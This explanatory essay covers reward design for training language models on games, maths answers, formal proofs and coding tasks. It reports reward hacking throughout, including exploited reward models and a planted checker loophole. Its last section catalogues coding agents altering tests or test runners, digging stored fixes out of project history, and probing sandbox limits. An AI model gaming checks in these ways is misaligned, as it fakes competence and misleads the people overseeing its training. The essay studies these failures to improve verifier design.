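# Choosing win conditions for language training games that are cheap to judge and reward real competence

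## What is a win condition, and what must a good one do?

A large language model learns in two broad stages. It first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a reader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of this second stage resembles play, because an attempt ends in a result, such as a right answer, a program that passes its tests or a beaten opponent, and the result becomes the model's reward. A task with this structure is a *training game*. Its *win condition* is the rule that turns a finished attempt or match into a win, a loss or a score.

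In a password game, for example, a program picks a secret word, such as "harbour". A second model, which is not being trained, receives the word and writes one-word hints, such as "ships", "shelter" and "quay". The model in training guesses after each hint. It scores 1 if a guess matches the secret word within five hints, and 0 otherwise. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) describes training one model to both give clues and guess in Codenames, a similar board game of word association.

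Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to write. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the first hint to the last guess. A *checker* is a program that applies the win condition by fixed rules, as the word-matcher does here.

The game can also have two competing guessers. Both read the same hints, and the first to name the word gets +1 while the other gets −1. This is a *zero-sum game* because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If copies of the same policy play both guessers, the training is *self-play*, and the opponent gets stronger whenever the policy does.

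### How a result changes the model

The simplest form of the update fits on one line. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives it in essentially this form:

change in weights = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes the text y in reply to the prompt x. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make y more likely. The step size α is a small positive number, r is the reward, and b is a *baseline*, roughly the policy's average reward on this task. The update makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

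A common way to get a baseline is to let the policy try the same task several times. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its reasoning model R1-Zero by drawing 16 attempts at each question and comparing each attempt with the group's average. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts win, the baseline is 0.25. Each winner then gets a push of +0.75 and each loser one of −0.25, before the method divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If all 16 attempts win or all 16 lose, every push is zero.

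The policy, then, learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so a task can be useless because it is too hard or too easy. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives p^G + (1 − p)^G as the chance that all G attempts in a group earn the same reward, where p is the policy's chance of winning. With 16 attempts and even odds of a win, this almost never happens. With a 2% chance of a win, it happens 72% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from that share of the computation, even if the checker never errs.

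*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a broader result for scores that are not simply 0 or 1. A scorer can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still teach very slowly if it gives almost equal scores to the outputs that the model being trained is likely to produce. The paper also showed that a scorer which gives clearly different scores to one model's outputs may give almost equal scores to another's. Whether a win condition teaches a model anything therefore depends partly on the model.

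### Three ways to decide a win

Some win conditions apply a fixed rule to the output. A Sudoku checker looks for repeated digits and needs no stored solution. DeepSeek-AI required R1-Zero to give its final answer to a maths problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, DeepSeek-AI ran the model's code against test cases.

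Other win conditions compare the result of an attempt with a fact that the environment recorded before the attempt began, as with the stored password. This works even where solving the task is hard, because the environment can build the question from the answer. In *RLVE* (2025), a paper on generated training problems, a program picks a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the result to integrate. The program doesn't need to integrate anything because it already has the original function. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with many steps. One model explores a simulated environment, reaches some outcome and describes it as a task, while the software saves the environment's state at that point. A second model then attempts the task and wins if it brings the environment to a matching state.

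The remaining option is a *judge*, a person or a language model who reads the attempt and decides. Judges can handle an essay or a piece of advice, for which no rule or stored fact exists, but they make errors of their own. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use neural reward models, which are networks that learn to score text, for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted. DeepSeek-AI did use such models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer risked the same problem.

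### The price of a verdict

A good win condition has to take little work to judge, because training needs many verdicts. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models on simple games for 400 steps, with 128 samples per step. If each sample is one game, that modest run needs 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes of human work per game, the judging would take one person about 4,270 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

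Five minutes is also a low estimate. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, experts needed over an hour on average to compare finished work. At an hour per verdict, the same small run would take one person about 25 years to judge. Large runs need far more verdicts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, which comes to about 5.3 million verdicts.

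Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, which helps the designer of a win condition. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, July 2025). A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as computing it. Some tasks are even harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test.

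Language model judges also seem to benefit when solutions are easier to check than to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how accurately models solve problems with how accurately they check solutions. Checking had a larger advantage on tasks including Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints.

People can also do their share of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for many programming problems. Wei describes this as a way to improve the asymmetry. The preparation can still take a lot of work, but the designer does it once per task rather than once per attempt.

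### The price of a wrong verdict

It is easy to make a win condition cheap to judge if that is the only goal, because a program can reward every attempt. But a win condition must also be sound, meaning that good attempts should win and bad ones should lose. A checker or judge can accept a bad attempt, which is a *false positive*, or reject a good one, which is a *false negative*.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong attempts that earn a reward. It is easy to confuse with the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong, and on hard tasks the two differ widely. Suppose 2% of the policy's attempts are right, and the checker rewards every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards all 20 right ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. So 49 of the 69 rewarded attempts, or about 71%, are wrong.

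The checker may look acceptable on an easier task. The table shows how, at the same 5% false-positive rate, wrong attempts make up a larger share of the rewarded ones as right attempts become rarer. The last column gives the false-positive rate that would hold that share to 10%.

| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are wrong, at a 5% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed to hold this to 10% |
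|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 71% | 0.23% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 0.06% |

The same effect makes verifiers harder to compare. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that a verifier's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, depends on how common correct attempts are. Low precision may therefore reflect a weak policy as much as a poor verifier.

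The 71% does less damage than one might think if the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a checker whose chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the attempt is right. In their model, the direction of learning depends on one quantity, J, which is the share of right attempts accepted minus the share of wrong attempts accepted. The policy improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative, and the size of J affects how fast this happens.

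In the example, J is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95, which is high enough for the update to favor right attempts. The average reward is 0.069, so a right attempt gets a push of about +0.93. A wrong attempt earns only 0.05 on average, so its average push is about −0.02. Most rewards go to wrong attempts, but any particular kind of wrong attempt loses far more often than it wins.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and learning did reverse where J changed sign. Other results fit the prediction less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one model reached 72.0% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A model from a different family collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the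 theory predicted only slower progress. We would treat a positive J as a good sign that a model will learn, but not as a guarantee.

The checker's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Suppose the 49 wrong attempts all use one trick that the checker always accepts. Each use now gets the full push of +0.93, the same as a right answer, and the trick starts out more than twice as common as right answers. The false-positive rate is still 5% and J is still 0.95, but training now strengthens the trick at least as readily as the skill.

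Controlled experiments support this. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors. When the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python", the policy solved only 0.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the planted error worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. This seems right to us, though most of the evidence comes from small models and mathematical tasks.

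Harder tasks therefore need stricter checkers. When correct attempts are rare, random false positives outnumber them, and a trick that fools the checker can start out more common than the real solution even if few attempts use it. Unfortunately, checkers probably tend to be worse on harder tasks. Rad and colleagues, for example, expect tests to cover less of what matters as programming problems get harder.

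A stricter checker can also reject right attempts. If it rejects half of them in the example, only 10 right attempts in 1,000 are left to learn from. The checker therefore needs to reject more wrong attempts without also rejecting unusual right ones. False negatives seem less harmful than false positives. In the Python experiments, at an equal J of 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% accuracy when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

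### Verifier's law

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, and so easy to train on:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by quality.

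Speed and scale are what we called cheapness, and low noise is close to soundness. Continuous reward matters because a model learns from differences in score. A score that separates a poor attempt from a terrible one can teach it something even when both would count as losses. The other properties depend on objective truth, a condition that is often only partly met. In *GDPval*, experts who compared the same work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. That makes the grader nearly as good as an expert, or wrong about a third of the time if we treat the experts' judgments as correct.

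Wei derives "verifier's law" from these properties: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others. There is now some direct evidence on this prediction.

The law is better read as a conjecture. No one has a scale of verifiability on which to test whether ease of training is proportional to it, and because the law covers only solvable tasks, a failure can easily be explained away by calling the task unsolvable. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could count against the law. The weaker claim, that reliable feedback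 that is easy to get makes training much easier, follows almost directly from the update formula, and we find it hard to dispute.

Even if the law is true, it is about what can be trained, and a designer can't use it to determine whether the thing checked is the thing wanted. Sometimes the two are the same, as in Wei's example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to problems such as fitting 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon. The only goal in that problem is a smaller outer hexagon, so it doesn't matter how the system finds it.

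A training game is usually different, because nobody needs the password. The designer wants a model that understands how words relate, and treats a win as evidence of that understanding. Suppose the designer trains the hint-giver under rules that forbid only the secret word. A policy that spells the word backwards, writing "ruobrah" for "harbour", will win nearly every round against a guesser that can reverse a string. The checker is fast and matches guesses to the stored word without error, but the policy has learned to spell backwards instead of learning how words relate.

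## What does a matched maths answer or a checked proof reward?

A maths problem with a stored answer has the same gap as the password game. The designer wants a model that can reason its way to answers nobody has stored, but an answer matcher checks only the final answer, so a match can be weak evidence of that ability.

### From a page of working to a 1 or a 0

An answer matcher first extracts the final answer from the attempt, usually by looking for a box or some other agreed marker. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces or the comma in "1,000". Next it tests whether the result is equivalent to the stored answer. It may compare the two strings, allow a small numerical difference, or use an algebra program to check that two expressions are equal. Finally, it gives a reward of 1 if the test succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

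The equivalence test is hard because the same quantity can be written in many ways. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a simple example when they audited six sets of physics problems in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the rope's tension. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), while the stored answer was (√6/18)P. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the stored answer. But the checker scored how similar the two expressions were in form, and gave the model zero.

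Numbers are easier to compare than formulas. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, and supplied values for the variables so that the answers were numbers instead of formulas. The rope problem could ask for the tension when each ball weighs 10 newtons, and any correct formula would give 1.36. This removes differences in notation, but the question can still be ambiguous. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that had not specified a convention, so the answer key had to allow for more than one choice.

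Simple answers can also be easy to guess. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* gives multiple-choice questions and the American competition AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 000 to 999, as examples of formats that checkers can mark very accurately. Although the checker is equally accurate on both, it rewards blind guesses a quarter of the time on questions with four options, but only about once in a thousand attempts on AIME.

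### Rule-based and model-based matchers

Rule-based matchers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the maths answers such matchers accept are right. The same matchers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers in maths, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. One audit of 226,000 rejected attempts found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these were rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Results also depend heavily on the settings. Four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the stored ones.

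A language model can instead judge whether the attempt agrees with the stored answer. In principle, this handles unusual notation better, but the measurements are mixed. On MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition-style problems, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The policy can also learn to exploit the matching model's mistakes. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward from a fine-tuned matching model diverged from true correctness at around step 450. Training with a rule-based matcher lost some final accuracy but did not break down in this way.

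A sensible compromise is to apply the rules first and use a model only when they reject an answer. One such system, TinyV, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%, though nobody has reported how many wrong answers its model accepts. Better matching can also make little difference to training. Another matching model, xVerify, was far more accurate than a popular rule-based matcher on a fixed set of answers, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

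False rejections become a larger share of all rejections as the policy improves. Suppose 95% of attempts are right, and the matcher rejects every wrong attempt and a tenth of the right ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rejects 50 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. A strong policy then has little to learn from the matcher except which notation it accepts. Policies do learn what form of answer a checker accepts. In an experiment where the checker rejected answers in English, the policy began to answer in Chinese.

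### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect matcher misgrades answers if the stored answer is wrong. When Chandra and colleagues first graded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they marked several correct answers wrong. They then went back to the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, the model scored 49 out of 50.

The audit by Ansari and colleagues suggests that such errors are common. For four of their six benchmarks, physicists looked for the cause of failure in all 250 questions on which the original grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The question or its stored answer was at fault in 143, the grader had rejected a right answer in 95, and the model was wrong in only 12. These counts cover only the rejected questions, so they don't mean that most answer keys are wrong. Still, the 143 faulty questions are more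 than a quarter of the 502 in those four benchmarks, and the physicists didn't look for faults in questions that the model had passed.

Some of the faults were unrelated to arithmetic. A question in another of the benchmarks required the energy of a quantum system but omitted which of two standard conventions it used. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a policy that picks the one the reference answer doesn't use loses every time, however well it reasons.

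In training, the harm from a wrong answer key depends on whether the policy makes the same mistake. If no attempt matches the key, every attempt scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. If some attempts match it, training strengthens the mistake and weakens the right answer.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how errors in real data affect training. They checked 600 questions from BIRD, a widely used set of questions that models answer by writing database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected questions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. Correcting 600 questions by hand is slow, but it only has to be done once and the gain is large.

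### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer matcher also rewards a correct number that the attempt never justified. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a set of such solutions in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. A sound solution uses t for the number of trucks, so 3t = 60 and t = 20. The flawed solution relies on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and the claim that the number must be 20 because 20 is the number that fits. A matcher scores both solutions 1, although the second contains no method that would help with another problem.

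In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on eight maths problems. A language model judged whether the reasoning in each correct attempt supported its answer. A small Llama model neared its highest training reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model took 170, so Llama would have looked like the faster learner on reward alone. But much less of Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers, and it gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, compared with Qwen's 32.1. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. Eight problems are unusually easy to memorise, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary training.

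Having a model grade the reasoning as well as the answer would catch some flawed solutions but miss others. Sun and colleagues tested nine models as graders on solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself, but GPT-5 caught the flaw in only 51.6% of the solutions, and the best grader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, caught it in 83.4%. People with at least a high school education caught the flaw in 74.5% of an easier subset. Some of the flaws were missing steps, which people caught only about half the time, so some of the misses may reflect disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out.

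The models' written reasoning suggests a more worrying cause. They often solved the problem first, saw that the answers agreed, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. In models whose internals the researchers could edit, replacing the internal signal for a right answer with the one for a wrong answer changed many verdicts. A grader that works this way is partly just comparing final answers, using more compute than that comparison needs.

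This is a serious problem for proofs in ordinary language, which may have no final answer to match. One approach is to train a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step. Sun and colleagues found that these models missed similar flaws. They have also done badly as the main reward in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when the same arguments were reworded, which suggests that the policy had partly learned a style. In another case, a small model's score on a grade-school maths test fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. A more cautious design uses the process reward model only when every attempt at a problem has failed. The answer key still determines who wins, and the step scores provide a signal where there would otherwise be none. This design avoided the reward hacking.

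### Proofs that a program can check

A program can check a formal proof, so no reader has to judge it. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it would reject an appeal to the Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium. In a training game, the designer supplies the statement, the policy writes a proof, and the policy wins if the proof compiles.

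Lean cannot check whether the statement matches what the designer meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A straightforward two-line version in Lean covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and a policy that tries to prove it will always lose.

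Such a task wastes computation, but a statement that is too easy does more harm. Suppose a designer asks for a proof that every even prime greater than 2 has some difficult property. No such primes exist, so the statement is true for any property, and a one-line proof wins. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five formal benchmarks, including empty statements like this one and statements that nobody could prove.

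People can check a short statement by reading it, but some statements rest on a lot of code. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that it could be proved, presumably because a mistaken definition would probably have made it false. That evidence is much weaker in a training game, because a policy proves whatever it can, and statements that a mistake has made easy will be among the first it proves.

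A Lean proof may also prove something other than the intended theorem. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A training game can avoid this by fixing the statement in advance and letting the policy write only the proof.

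Checking a formal proof usually takes little computing power, but some proofs need a lot. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean can also help judge ordinary maths answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that takes the answer most of the policy's attempts agree on, translates it into a Lean statement, and looks for a proof before rewarding it. The translation is imperfect, and about 15% of the answers that pass are wrong. Even so, training three models this way worked about as well as training them on the true answers. In one case the average score across nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 after training on the true answers.

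### How much error can training absorb?

Experiments from 2026 give conflicting answers, partly because they introduce different kinds of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports one of the more reassuring results, from a Qwen model learning to write short Python programs. For each group of attempts, the experiment flipped all the test results with a fixed probability. At probabilities up to 20%, the model's score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with clean rewards, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The study had only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the true effect at 20% could be anywhere from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

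These flips do little damage because, under the update formula, flipping every reward in a group reverses every push. If the chance of a flip is p, the average push is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one. This multiplier is the quantity J from Rad and colleagues, with both error rates equal to p. At p = 20%, training still moves in the right direction at 60% of its normal strength. The experiment also draws new flips each time a problem comes up, so mistakes don't persist. Flipping individual attempts scrambles the comparison within a group, and it did more damage. At a rate of only 10%, the best score fell from 90.0 to 86.4.

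A wrong answer in the key causes the same grading mistake every time the problem is used. Zhu and Kang studied this with a Qwen maths model, using the model's own wrong answers as the key. They took an existing set of supposedly wrong answers and removed the ones that were actually right, which made up at least 16.4% of the set. Trained only on the remaining wrong answers, the model finished 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on correct answers and did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. With 10% of the answers wrong, the average drop was 1.5 points. When half the answers were wrong, five alternative training algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, did not close the gap.

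A model's own mistakes make an especially bad answer key because the model produces them so often. Suppose 40% of attempts match the key's wrong answer and 30% give the right one. The average reward is 0.4, so training reinforces each attempt that matches the key by 0.6 and penalises each right attempt by 0.4. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

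Rahman and colleagues used the same kind of error and found that it did less harm. They replaced some of the stored answers to 2,048 problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced as they did with clean answers. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even at 70%. Llama models got worse at 50%, and so did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs, which their earlier training had probably covered much less.

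Gupta and Joshi reconcile the first two results by the type of error, since random flips do less harm than wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes. This cannot explain why Rahman and colleagues found more tolerance than Zhu and Kang. Part of the reason may be that Zhu and Kang stress the loss compared with clean training, while Rahman and colleagues stress the gain over the starting point. A model can keep most of a 30-point gain and still end several points below one trained on clean data. The stated error rates may also be too high. If some of the replacement answers were right, as in the dataset Zhu and Kang cleaned, fewer than 70% of the answers were wrong.

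A model's tolerance of wrong answers also depends on what it learned before the game began. Rahman and colleagues gave a small Llama model extra training on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, followed by worked examples of reasoning. It then improved even when 70% of the answers were wrong, whereas the standard version did not. A designer therefore cannot assume that an error rate that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

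### Gains that the reward did not cause

Some models improve even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the Qwen model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

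Researchers disagree about what caused the gains. One explanation is that the training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that strengthens the model's existing habits, and this model's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code happened to help. Another is that the model had seen the test during its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. But a third group found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and calculated that the bias from limiting updates was too small to matter. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model.

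Shao and colleagues also reported that training entirely on wrong answers came within 5 points of training on right ones. That finding looks weaker now because Zhu and Kang found right answers among the supposedly wrong ones in Shao and colleagues' dataset. With the right answers removed, the gap on MATH-500 was 9 points. Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as the answer key, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A random key differs from a random reward because it rewards almost no attempts, and the few it does reward are wrong answers that happened to match.

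A higher score after training is therefore poor evidence that the win condition taught the skill. In the random-reward experiment, training with correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than training with random ones. A fair test compares the trained model with one copy trained on random rewards and another rewarded only for format, using problems published after the model was built. Gupta and Joshi recommend all of these checks, along with testing more than one family of models. In their survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so peculiarities of those models could affect much of the evidence.

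## What do unit tests reward in code?

Programming problems avoid much of the trouble with notation, because a checker can run the policy's code instead of reading it. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so two solutions that look very different can both pass. But tests cover only the cases that someone wrote down. If the policy is an agent (a model that can open files and run commands), it may also find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

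### From an old bug fix to a training task

Many training tasks for coding agents come from bugs that people have already fixed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an automated way to build such tasks. The software takes a change that developers made to a public project in response to a reported problem, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its earlier state. The policy gets the report and the old code, and wins if its own change, called a *patch*, passes the tests. To confirm that a task works, the software checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix.

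The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which draws its problems from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set contains *regression tests*, which pass both before and after a correct fix, and so catch a patch that breaks something else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

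Suppose a calendar program treats every even year as a leap year, and a user reports that its February 2022 has 29 days. One test checks that February has 28 days in 2022, and it fails on the old code. Two regression tests check for 28 days in 2023 and 29 in 2024. The policy's patch treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, passes all three tests and earns a reward of 1. But the patched program gives 29 days for February 1900, which had 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

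These tests are too weak, because wrong code passes them. Tests can also be too narrow. If a test calls a function named "is_leap_year", which the report never mentioned, a correct patch that uses another name will fail. The agent can also get around the tests with code that returns the expected numbers for 2022, 2023 and 2024 but has no rule for any other year.

### Wrong code that passes

A patch gets the same reward with or without the century rule, so training doesn't push the policy to include it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often real tests miss something that matters to a project. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had screened for quality. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had once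 accepted, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR still found that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. On average, the agents scored 24 points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

Some of these patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, which is the calendar problem on a larger scale. Others were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dates from 2025. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The result is therefore better evidence of what tests miss than of what agents can't do.

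### Right code that fails

OpenAI looked for the opposite error, in which tests reject correct code. It chose 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation" that the problem description never named, so many valid patches failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

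METR's results look much better for the tests. In its study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. The two results may be compatible. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are concentrated among such problems. It also counted any test that could reject good work, even if the test hadn't rejected a valid patch. METR counted actual rejections in a small sample from three projects.

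In training, a problem with narrow tests mostly wastes attempts. The Qwen Team found that tasks no attempt had solved were far more likely to have unclear descriptions or mismatched tests than tasks with high pass rates. The team built an agent to inspect each task and filter out the bad ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved scores on two benchmarks and left scores on a third about the same. The agent makes mistakes, especially when judging whether tests match the description, which requires working out what the tests cover.

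Narrow tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A model trained on the answer can include the unnecessary details that the tests require, so it can score higher than a better programmer.

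OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked solutions. Epoch AI's page tracking results on the benchmark, titled *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, while noting that it also had some contamination. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that the newer benchmark also had a leak, because agents could read the project's full history. CAIS had to hide the history and block the network.

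### Getting round the tests

A task built from an old fix always has a solution somewhere, perhaps in the project's later history, on the internet or in a newer release of the software. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut network access where a task didn't need it. It then ran an automated review of the training behaviour of Qwen-Turbo, one of its models, and sorted suspicious behaviour into seven classes. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

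| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to tests the agent can see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch around the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
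| Altering the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the attempts that actively sought a solution or an outside fix passed more often than average. Retrieving a solution was rare, but it accounts for about one in twenty passing attempts. The Qwen Team takes the low pass rates in the other five classes as a sign that cleaning the environments made those tricks less useful. That may be right, but the table isn't enough to establish it. If agents resort to tricks mainly on problems they are failing, a trick could raise their chances considerably and the attempts that use it could still pass less often than average. The correlations are also weak, ranging from −0.11 to +0.05.

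There is some evidence that agents behave this way. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave eight models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The environment had no network access and no trace of the later fix, so agents could search for the fix but not find it. Gui sorted the searches by severity. In the mildest, agents looked for later changes using the project's ordinary history tools. In more serious ones, they searched the history's raw storage for deleted material. In the most serious, they searched the machine outside the project or probed the limits of the sandbox.

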